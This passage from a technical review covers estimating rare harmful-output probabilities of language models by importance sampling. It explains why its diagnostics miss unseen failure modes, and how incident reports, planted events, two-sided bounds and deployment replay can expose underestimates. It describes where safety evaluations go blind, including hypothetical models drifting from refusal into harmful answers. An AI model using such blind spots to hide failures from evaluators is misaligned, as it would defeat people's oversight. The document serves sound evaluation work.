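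For adaptive search, their most important criticism is that the formula uses only the weights, not the samples themselves. After sequential Monte Carlo copies promising partial texts and drops the rest, all the weights are equal, so the ESS returns to N even if all N texts are copies of one text. An evaluator should at least count the distinct beginnings that have survived. A low count means the search has lost variety, though a high count doesn't prove that any of the surviving beginnings leads to the neglected failures.

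Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by |h| before applying the formula, so that the result again depends on h. When h is the event indicator Φ, the result is the in-event ESS. This version avoids the false alarms caused by harmless texts, but it still cannot detect a missed mode.

Sanz-Alonso proposes another version for cases where the variance of the weights may be infinite. It replaces the sum of squares with a KL divergence,

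ESS_KL = N / exp(Σ w̄ᵢ log(N w̄ᵢ)),

where w̄ᵢ is a sample's share of the total weight. If one of 1,000 samples has half the weight and the others split the rest equally, the usual ESS is 4 and this version is 63. It reacts less to a single large weight, which is reasonable when the chi-square divergence exaggerates the required sample size. For equal weights both versions equal N, so they are equally blind to a mode that is absent.

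### Reading the tail of the weights

The Pareto tail index, k, describes how quickly large weights become rare. In the simplest case, the chance of a weight above x falls in proportion to x^(−1/k) for large x. The weights then have a finite variance only if k is below 1/2 and a finite average only if k is below 1. The index can therefore indicate an infinite variance, which the ordinary ESS cannot do, as Elvira and colleagues stress.

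A simple way to estimate k is to divide each of the m largest weights by the (m+1)th largest and average the logarithms of these ratios. Pareto smoothed importance sampling, a method by Vehtari and Gelman, instead fits a Pareto curve to the largest weights and replaces them with smoothed values from the curve.

A maximum length keeps the variance of text weights finite, but the index still usefully describes the weights a batch can reach. In the two-word example, the simple estimate from the top 1% of weights is about 0.3 for 10 tokens, 1 for 100 and 2.2 for 500. The values for 100 and 500 tokens are a correct sign that the batch is missing heavier texts, because a curve with a tail that thick extends far beyond the largest weight observed.

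The index can therefore warn about texts outside the batch if they continue a trend within it. It can miss a separate mode, which need not continue any trend. In the two-mode example, all the hits in a typical batch have the same weight, so the estimated index is zero, the best possible value. The evaluator should compute the index from the in-event weights only, because including harmless texts can cause the same false alarm as the full-batch ESS.

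### Repeating the calculation

An evaluator who distrusts the standard error can split the samples into K batches and compare the K estimates. The standard deviation of these estimates, divided by √K, is another estimate of the standard error. When all the samples are independent draws from one proposal, this adds little information, and agreement between the batches is no better evidence of accuracy than a small standard error. Repeating the whole run is more useful for random walks and methods that copy partial texts, because the samples within a run depend on each other and the ordinary formula can greatly understate the error.

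Disagreement is a real warning, even if only one batch differs, because that batch may be the only one to include the main mode.

Bootstrapping, which redraws samples with replacement from the stored batch, is a weaker check than comparing separate batches, because any mode missing from the stored batch is also missing from every batch redrawn from it. Yang and colleagues used bootstrapping to extend batches of 64,000 stored texts to as many as 256,000, and they note that it can mislead when the stored texts lack rare contributions.

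Watching the estimate as the sample grows can reveal weight collapse. In the two-word example with 500 tokens, the typical estimate of the total probability rises from roughly 0.001 at 10,000 samples to 0.02 at a million and 0.1 at 100 million. A steady climb like this means the sampler is still drawing heavier texts. A sudden jump followed by a slow decline in proportion to 1/N is also a bad sign, because it means one heavy text has entered the average.

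A missed mode produces neither pattern until one of its texts is sampled, which takes a million samples on average. Until then, the two-mode estimate stays within a few percent of 10⁻⁷. If the first such text is sample 200,000, the estimate jumps to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶.

### Agreement between random walks

For the Gelman–Rubin statistic, the evaluator chooses a quantity to monitor in several random walks of n steps and calculates

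R̂² = (n − 1)/n + (variance of the walks' averages) / (average variance within a walk).

The walks pass if R̂ is close to 1, and a common limit is 1.1. Long walks can meet that limit even when the standard deviation of their averages is 46% of the typical standard deviation within one walk.

A high value is useful evidence that the walks have not mixed, but a low value may only mean that they all started in the same region and stayed there. If 1% of starting texts lie in a mode that walks can't reach from outside, ten walks have about a 90% chance of all starting outside it.

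Monitoring the event itself does not help much. If no walk produces a hit, the variance between walks and the variance within them are both zero, so R̂ is undefined. If one of ten walks spends 10 of its 1,000 steps in the event and the other nine never reach it, the variance of the walks' averages is 0.00001 and the average variance within a walk is about 0.001, so R̂ is about 1.005. The walks easily pass, although all the evidence about the event comes from one of them. When a yes-or-no outcome is rare, the variance within walks can be so much larger than the variance between them that R̂ stays close to 1 even when the walks completely disagree about whether the event occurs.

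### Why no statistic can find an unseen region

All these checks fail on missed modes for the same reason, and a better formula cannot get around it. Let B be any region of text fixed before sampling, and let its probability under the proposal be at most d/N. The chance that none of N independent samples falls in B is

(1 − q(B))^N ≥ 1 − N q(B) ≥ 1 − d.

Consider two judges, with the same base model and proposal. One counts every text in B as harmless, the other counts every text in B as a failure, and they agree on all other texts. If no sample falls in B, the evaluator sees the same texts, weights and verdicts with either judge, so any statistic computed from them has the same value. But the true probability of the event differs between the two cases by the base model's probability of B, which can be large.

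The probability of an alarm can therefore differ by at most d between the two situations. In the two-mode example, the neglected mode B has a proposal probability of one in a million and N is 1,000, so d is 0.001. A diagnostic that detected the missing mode 95% of the time would also raise an alarm at least 94.9% of the time when B was harmless and the estimate was right.

Adaptive search is subject to the same limit. If each new draw has at most a d/N chance of landing in B, regardless of the earlier draws, the total chance of reaching B in N draws is at most d. Until a draw lands in B, the search receives the same feedback in both situations.

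The evaluator has to fix the region in advance because every batch leaves most possible texts unsampled, and those texts together may hold nearly all the probability. The argument also assumes that the evaluator has only the samples. An evaluator who suspected that B was dangerous could examine it directly.

Sanz-Alonso and Wang prove a related result for a region defined by the weights. Let ρ be the average squared weight, and let B contain all texts with weights above αρ, where α is between 0 and 1. Because the average weight is 1, B's probability under the proposal is at most 1/(αρ), so N samples all miss B with probability at least 1 − N/(αρ). In the two-word example with 100 tokens, ρ is about 13,800. With α = 1/2, 100 samples have at least a 98.5% chance of missing every text with a weight above 6,900, and those texts account for about 10% of the base probability.

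### What a defensive mixture can guarantee

The impossibility argument requires a region that the proposal almost never reaches. A whole-text defensive mixture, which takes a share a of its samples from the base model, limits how large the base probability of such a region can be. If a fixed region has base probability b, the mixture gives it a probability of at least ab. The chance that N samples all miss it is at most

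(1 − ab)^N ≤ e^(−abN).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives b ≈ 3/(aN), so any fixed region with a base probability above 3/(aN) has at least a 95% chance of appearing in the batch. With N = 10,000 and a = 0.5, this threshold is 6 × 10⁻⁴.

Unlike the other checks, this guarantee does not depend on how the weights look or how good the proposal is, but it is very weak for a rare event. In the two-mode example, an unseen region could hold 6,000 times as much probability as the estimate of 10⁻⁷. Lowering the limit to 10⁻⁷ with a = 0.5 would take 60 million samples. Naive sampling gives the same guarantee with 30 million, because the 3/(aN) limit is just the rule of 3 applied to the aN samples that come from the base model. The proposal's samples may greatly improve the estimate for the modes they reach, but they do not lower the limit on what an unseen region could hold.

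The mixture would change little in the two-mode failure, because the original proposal already produces the neglected mode at about its base rate. Mixing helps more when a proposal has made some failures much rarer than they are under the base model. It raises their rate to at least a fraction a of the base rate, but it can't make them common.

The table shows how each check responds to the two faults, and when a proposal that gives accurate estimates could fail it.

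| Check | Weight collapse | Missed mode | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | Often detects it but understates the error | Blind | Only with too few hits |
| Full-batch ESS | Often detects it, including among harmless texts | Blind | Common |
| Average weight equal to 1 | Sometimes detects it | Blind if the event is rare | Common |
| In-event ESS | Often detects it but understates the error | Blind | Only with too few hits |
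| Largest in-event share | Often detects it | Blind in one batch; averaging needs very many | Only with too few hits |
| Pareto tail index of hits | Detects it if the observed tail is thick | Blind | Possible with few hits |
| Agreement between batches | Detects it if heavy texts reach some batches | Blind until a batch includes the mode | Only with small batches |
| Stability as samples grow | Shows a climb or jumps | Blind until the mode appears | Common early on |
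| Gelman–Rubin statistic | Does not measure it | Detects it only if walks reach different modes | Possible if the monitored score is irrelevant |
| Whole-text defensive mixture | Caps every weight at 1/a | Limits a fixed unseen region to about 3/(aN) | None |

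## What evidence from outside the sample can expose a wrong estimate?

No statistic computed from a batch can detect a failure mode that the batch lacks, but evaluators can often look for missing failures in user incident reports, red-team findings and company logs. They can also test their method on events whose probability they already know.

### Scoring failures found elsewhere

The easiest check is to compute how likely the proposal was to generate a failure that came from another source. The evaluator feeds the text to the target and proposal models, multiplies each model's token probabilities to get p and q, and computes the weight w = p/q, as for any sample.

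Suppose a base model nearly always refuses a harmful request. It begins to comply in 4 out of 10 million answers, and half of those turn out harmful, which gives a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷. One refusal in 500,000 also turns into the harmful answer a few sentences later, which adds 2 × 10⁻⁶. The evaluator samples from a proposal in which an altered copy of the model writes the opening and the base model writes the rest. The altered copy complies in 99.9% of its openings. In 1,000 samples, about 500 are harmful, each with a weight of 4 × 10⁻⁷. The estimate is 2 × 10⁻⁷ with a standard error of 3%, but the true probability is 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, 11 times higher.

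Then a user reports a harmful answer that began with a refusal. The base model gives that opening a probability close to 1, while the copy used as the proposal gives it 0.001. The two models assign the same probability to every later token, so the answer's weight is about 1,000, which is 2.5 billion times the weight of the other hits. If this answer had been among the 1,000 samples, the estimate would have been about 1. The proposal produces such an answer about once in 500 million tries, so the evaluator would almost certainly not have found the problem by drawing more samples. The ratios for individual tokens also show that the mismatch is in the first few words.

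We can judge whether a weight is too large by comparing it with Nμ̂, which is N times the estimate. All event texts with weights above Nμ have a combined probability of at most 1/N under the proposal, so a batch of N samples often contains none of them. In this example Nμ̂ is 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the incident's weight is five million times larger. Yang and colleagues call under-coverage severe when a text is less likely under the proposal than under the base model, so that its weight is above 1. But a weight below 1 can also be a serious warning, since the neglected mode in the two-mode example had a weight of 0.9.

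A large weight shows that the proposal undersamples a text, but not that the text accounts for much of the risk. How likely it is to do so depends partly on where the text came from. A failure from ordinary use is close to a random draw from the base model's failures, 91% of which are drifting refusals in this example. A failure found by a red team may be text that the base model would almost never write.

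The evaluator can keep the beginning of the text and have the base model finish it many times. The probability of the beginning times the share of continuations that fail is a lower limit on μ. If the first 12 tokens have a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 20 of 100 continuations fail, this one beginning contributes about 6 × 10⁻⁷ to μ, which is three times the entire estimate.

Finding no large weights is also informative if there are enough texts. If 30 independent failures from the base model all have moderate weights, texts with large weights make up less than 10% of the event's probability, at 95% confidence. Collections of incidents are seldom as representative as independent samples, because users report what they notice and filters catch what their designers expected. The evaluator also has to score each text with the prompt and sampling settings that produced it, and use only texts that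 played no part in building the proposal. A proposal will tend to cover the examples used to build it, such as the harmful answers from which Angell and colleagues build their steering vectors.

### How a few incidents can refute a tiny estimate

Even without the text of an incident, the number of incidents can be enough. Suppose the estimate is 10⁻⁹ and the model has given 200 million answers under the conditions the estimate describes. The expected number of failures is 0.2. If failures are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing k or more is

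1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2 + … + 0.2^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

This gives 18% for at least one failure, 1.8% for at least two and 0.11% for at least three. One incident is therefore weak evidence against the estimate, but three are strong. With three incidents, the 95% interval for the true probability runs from 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 4 × 10⁻⁸. For smaller estimates, one incident is enough to be strong evidence against them. If the probability of a harmful answer to a certain request were 5 × 10⁻¹², as Angell and colleagues estimated for Phi-4, ten million answers would have a 1 in 20,000 chance of including a harmful one.

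Unreported incidents don't weaken this test, because they would only make the true count higher. But the evaluator must err on the high side when counting the model's answers, since too low a total makes the incidents look more surprising than they are. Someone also has to check that each incident was a real failure and count ten reports of one conversation as a single incident. An evaluator who has made 1,000 estimates should also expect about one of them to look this bad by chance.

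The test works in only one direction. If the 200 million answers contained no known failures, the rule of 3 would give an upper limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ on the failure rate, but that limit would be valid only if someone would have noticed every failure.

### When the judge is wrong more often than the model

Let s be the share of real failures that the judge flags and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The probability that the judge flags an answer is then

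sμ + f(1 − μ).

If the true failure rate is μ = 10⁻⁷ and the judge flags a fraction s = 0.9 of real failures and f = 10⁻⁴ of other answers, it flags about one answer in 10,000, and only about one in 1,100 of those is a real failure. Removing every real failure would lower the measured rate by less than 0.1%. Importance sampling can't correct this, because it estimates the probability that the judge flags an answer.

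The judge's false positives can also make a good proposal look bad. An altered copy that seldom refuses will seldom produce the ordinary refusals that the judge sometimes mislabels as failures. The importance sampling estimate leaves out most of these mistakes, while a reference estimate from naive sampling includes them. The importance sampling estimate therefore looks far too low, even though it may be closer to the real failure rate. Reading the hits from naive sampling can show whether the gap comes from the judge or the proposal.

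People can correct for most false positives by reading hits drawn at random in proportion to their weights. If they confirm 80 out of 100, they should multiply the estimate by 0.8. They should also read the heaviest hits, since one mislabeled text could account for most of the estimate. In ten million naive samples, a judge with a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁴ flags about 1,000 harmless texts, which a small team can read.

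Missed failures are harder to find. If people read 300 texts that the judge passed and find no failures, at most about 1% of the passed texts are failures under the proposal. But a failure in that 1% could have a weight of 0.9 while the known hits have weights around 10⁻⁷. The estimate also depends on the judge's threshold. Angell and colleagues use a judge that gives scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they count 0.75 and above as harmful. Repeating the estimate with a threshold of 0.5 or 1 would show how much borderline answers affect it.

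### Planting events with known probabilities

An evaluator can also run the whole procedure on an event whose probability is known. If the event is the appearance of a word, the evaluator can compute its probability with the first-hit calculation of Yang and colleagues, even when the word almost never appears. This test can reveal programming errors, intervals that are too narrow, and training that regularly loses modes.

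The planted events should resemble the target in rarity, text length, number of routes and search difficulty. The search signals in Yang and colleagues' word tests were unusually good, so a fairer test might define the event as the appearance of any of six words and use a signal that favors only two of them. The evaluator can then compare the estimate for each word with its reference probability to see which modes the proposal missed.

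Ideally, one person chooses the planted events and another builds the proposals, so nobody tunes the method to the answers. If all 59 tests give estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the method succeeds at least 95% of the time on events of that kind.

But harmful behavior may not be an event of that kind. Researchers can plant only the modes they think of, and they may miss the one that matters. Yang and colleagues write that constructing events that are realistic, rare and verifiable "is an entire research topic of its own".

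### Why agreement between proposals is weak evidence

An evaluator might build one proposal by steering the model away from refusals and another by rewarding a condition that the failure requires, then compare the two estimates. If they differ greatly, at least one is wrong. The larger one is usually more credible, because an unbiased estimate that cannot be negative has at most a 10% chance of being ten times too high, but it can be ten times too low almost every time.

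Markov's inequality gives a lower limit on the true probability, μ. A single unbiased estimate divided by 20 is below μ at least 95% of the time. For the larger of two estimates, the divisor is 40. If the estimates are 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, the lower limit is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which rules out the smaller estimate at 95% confidence. The limit requires fresh samples drawn after the proposals are final. It doesn't apply to estimators that divide by the sum of the weights, because they are not exactly unbiased.

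Agreement between estimates is much less informative than disagreement. In *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) report a colleague's observation that very different algorithms can produce nearly the same value with high apparent confidence and all be far from the truth.

Suppose each proposal has a 30% chance of missing the main mode, and that two proposals that miss it give the same low estimate. If their failures are independent, agreement lowers the chance that the first estimate is wrong from 30% to about 16%. But if the second proposal misses the mode 90% of the time when the first does, agreement lowers that chance only to about 29%. Proposals can easily fail together if they share a judge, an altered copy of the model, a set of example failures or a language.

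The evaluator can learn more by taking the hits from each proposal and computing their weights under the other. A very large weight exposes a gap in the other proposal's coverage as clearly as a reported incident would. The evaluator can then combine the proposals into a mixture that covers both sets of hits, though the mixture will still miss any mode that neither proposal produces.

### Bounds from both sides

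Importance sampling tends to underestimate μ, so the evaluator would like a second estimate that tends to overestimate it. If the two were close, μ would probably lie near both. Grosse and colleagues developed this idea for the marginal likelihood, the probability that a statistical model gives to a set of data. Like μ, the marginal likelihood is a sum over far too many possibilities to list.

For a rare event, the simplest version uses failures drawn from the base model itself. These are exact samples from q*, and averaging 1/w over them gives

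Σ q*(y) q(y)/p(y) = Σ [p(y)/μ] × [q(y)/p(y)] = r/μ,

where the sums cover the event and r is the proposal's hit rate. Dividing r by the average of 1/w therefore gives an estimate of μ. Its chance of being more than ten times too low is at most 10%, by the same inequality.

In the two-mode example, r is about 0.5 and the ordinary estimate is 10⁻⁷. A single exact sample has a 90% chance of coming from the neglected mode B, with a weight of 0.9. The upper estimate is then 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which is useless as a measure of μ but so far from the ordinary estimate that something must be badly wrong. If the sample comes from A instead, the upper estimate is 0.5 × 2 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁷. The two estimates then agree, though both are too low by a factor of ten. With three independent exact samples, this false agreement requires all three to come from A, which has a one in a thousand chance of happening.

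Grosse and colleagues found this one-step version too loose for their problems, even with exact samples. They use many intermediate distributions, each close to the next. The calculation runs forward through them to get the lower estimate, then backward from an exact sample to get the upper one. The chance that the lower estimate is above the true value by more than b, in natural logarithms, is less than e^(−b). The same limit applies to the chance that the upper estimate is below the true value by more than b. For b = 3, a factor of about 20, each chance is less than 5%.

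*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* applies the same idea to text. The average logarithm of the method's estimate is at most log μ in ordinary runs, and at least log μ in runs that include an exact sample from the target among the partial texts.

Exact samples are hard to get because naive sampling takes 1/μ runs on average to produce one. A few may be enough to reveal a fault, though, whereas an accurate naive estimate needs about a hundred. Hits from the proposal can't replace exact samples. Grosse and colleagues warn that with approximate samples, the upper estimate can fall below the truth if the sampler missed an important mode. In the two-mode example, using the proposal's hits would give 10⁻⁷ again.

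Grosse and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on simulated data. They draw hidden values from the model and generate data from them, which gives one exact sample of the hidden values given the data. A similar method can create test events for text. The evaluator generates an answer, notes its 10th, 20th and 30th words, and defines the event as having those words in those positions. Such events are often rarer than one in a million, and the original answer is an exact sample from the event. The evaluator can then use the two-sided bounds to get a reference probability. Grosse and colleagues say that success in their simulated tests gives only a rough indication of accuracy on real cases.

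### Settling for an upper limit

Another approach is to estimate an upper bound that μ is unlikely to exceed, rather than μ itself. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) does this for simulated physical systems such as self-driving cars, by estimating the probability of a larger set that contains the whole event. A poorly chosen set makes the bound loose but still valid.

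The set is guaranteed to contain the event under an assumption called "orthogonal monotonicity", which means that if some combination of inputs causes a failure, any combination at least as extreme in every input also causes one. So if a test is safe, every milder combination is safe too. Each safe test rules out a whole box of inputs, and the event must lie outside all the boxes.

The boxes together have a jagged edge, which makes sampling inefficient, so Arief and colleagues train a neural network to learn a smoother boundary. They then move the boundary until everything it marks as safe lies inside the boxes. They use an optimizer to find the most likely point in each part of the enlarged set, and their final proposal is a mixture of normal distributions centered on those points.

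In a two-dimensional test with probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴, a simple cross-entropy method found only one of two important regions. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its reported relative error was usually below 5%. Adaptive multilevel splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. The new method's upper bounds stayed above the true value, but they were up to a hundred times looser without the neural network. In a driving simulation with 15 random inputs, 1,000 runs took about 400 seconds and gave a bound with a relative error of around 1%. Arief and colleagues calculate that naive sampling would have needed 3.7 months to check whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief and Bai, 2021) presents the same framework and repeats the warning about underestimates that no diagnostic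 detects.

This guarantee seems hard to transfer to text, because words have no natural order from mild to extreme, and adding a sentence can turn a harmful answer into a harmless one. Finding that one text is safe therefore doesn't show that any other text is safe. The search for the most likely points also assumes normally distributed inputs. Arief and colleagues suggest training a map to a space where the event is monotone, but the evaluator would then have to prove that the map never places a failure among the safe texts.

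If a failure has a necessary condition, the probability of that condition is an upper limit on the probability of the failure. For example, an agent cannot delete important data without issuing a delete command, so this failure is at most as probable as a delete command. If agents issue delete commands in 1% of runs, naive sampling can easily measure the limit, but a limit of 1% is of little use. A narrower condition gives a tighter limit, but it is harder to measure and more likely to exclude a real failure by mistake.

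### Estimates that rest on other assumptions

Two importance samplers can easily share a weakness, so an estimate from a different kind of method is a better check. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test set to forecast how likely the riskiest query in a much larger deployment is to produce the behavior. They measure the probability p that each test query produces the behavior, convert it to the score −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high.

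Under this pattern, −log p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If it falls from 20 with 100 queries to 15 with 1,000, the forecast is 11.25 with 10,000 queries and 8.4 with 100,000. The corresponding probabilities are 2 × 10⁻⁹, 3 × 10⁻⁷, 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴.

In their main test, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous substances to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but some misses were so large that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Most of these tests used the probability of one specified harmful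 sentence, which a model can compute directly but which leaves out other wordings.

These forecasts can miss a mode among the queries. If one query in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, and the fitted line will describe only the other queries. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. But these forecasts more often overestimate and importance sampling more often underestimates, so agreement between the two methods is more reassuring than agreement between estimates from two proposals.

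Logit-path extrapolation, the line-fitting method that beat importance sampling on Qwen 3 4B, has no published typical error for its probabilities. It can also miss the same modes as a proposal. In the two-mode example, suppose a single choice decides which kind of answer the model gives. Along the series of models from the altered copy to the original, the probability of mode A falls steadily from 0.5 to 10⁻⁷, while that of mode B stays near 10⁻⁶ and exceeds A's only in the last seventh of the series. A line fitted where failures are common predicts 10⁻⁷, the same wrong answer as importance sampling.

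In deployment simulation, OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model before release and measures how often the model's new answers show misbehavior. The method uses neither a proposal nor an invented distribution of prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares the predictions with rates after release. Among misbehaviors whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. For six of nine categories of disallowed content, its rate estimates were more accurate than those from deliberately challenging prompts.

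The simplest alternative to deployment simulation is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Deployment simulation was more accurate than that assumption in eight of eleven categories with large changes, but in only three of nine with small ones. An outside summary, *The Core Methodology*, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. One source of error is that an older model wrote the assistant's side of the replayed conversations, and the new model might have taken them in a different direction.

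Deployment simulation is naive sampling with realistic prompts, because it counts failures directly. Eshra and colleagues point out that it loses resolution once events become rare enough. A replay of 100,000 conversations without a failure is still consistent with a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the replay cannot include requests that people only start sending after release. Outside evaluators usually can't run it because real conversations are private, as OpenAI acknowledges. A developer, though, can use every failure the replay finds as a held-out text to score under a proposal.

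### What a report should state

A published estimate should tell readers what was measured and which failures the method could have missed. The report should include:

- **Base distribution:** the model version, system prompt, source of the prompts, temperature, truncation settings and maximum length.
- **Event:** the judge, its threshold, how many hits people read and how many they confirmed.
- **Proposal:** how the evaluator built it, the search signal, any example failures used, and every version or run that the evaluator discarded.
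- **Samples:** the number of draws and hits, the estimate with its interval, and the in-event effective sample size, which describes only the modes in the batch.
- **Naive samples:** how many the evaluator drew from the base model, how many failed, and the resulting upper limit.
- **Outside failures:** how many the evaluator scored, where they came from, and their largest weight under the proposal.
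- **Planted events:** how closely they resembled the target, and how often the interval contained the known probability.
- **Other estimates:** results from different methods, especially those that disagree.
- **Untested routes:** languages, long conversations, tools or kinds of prompt that the evaluator didn't examine.

The headline should give both the estimate and the upper limit from naive sampling. In the two-mode example, if 100,000 naive samples had contained no failures, the headline would be "about 10⁻⁷ for the failures this proposal reaches, and below 3 × 10⁻⁵ for all failures at 95% confidence".
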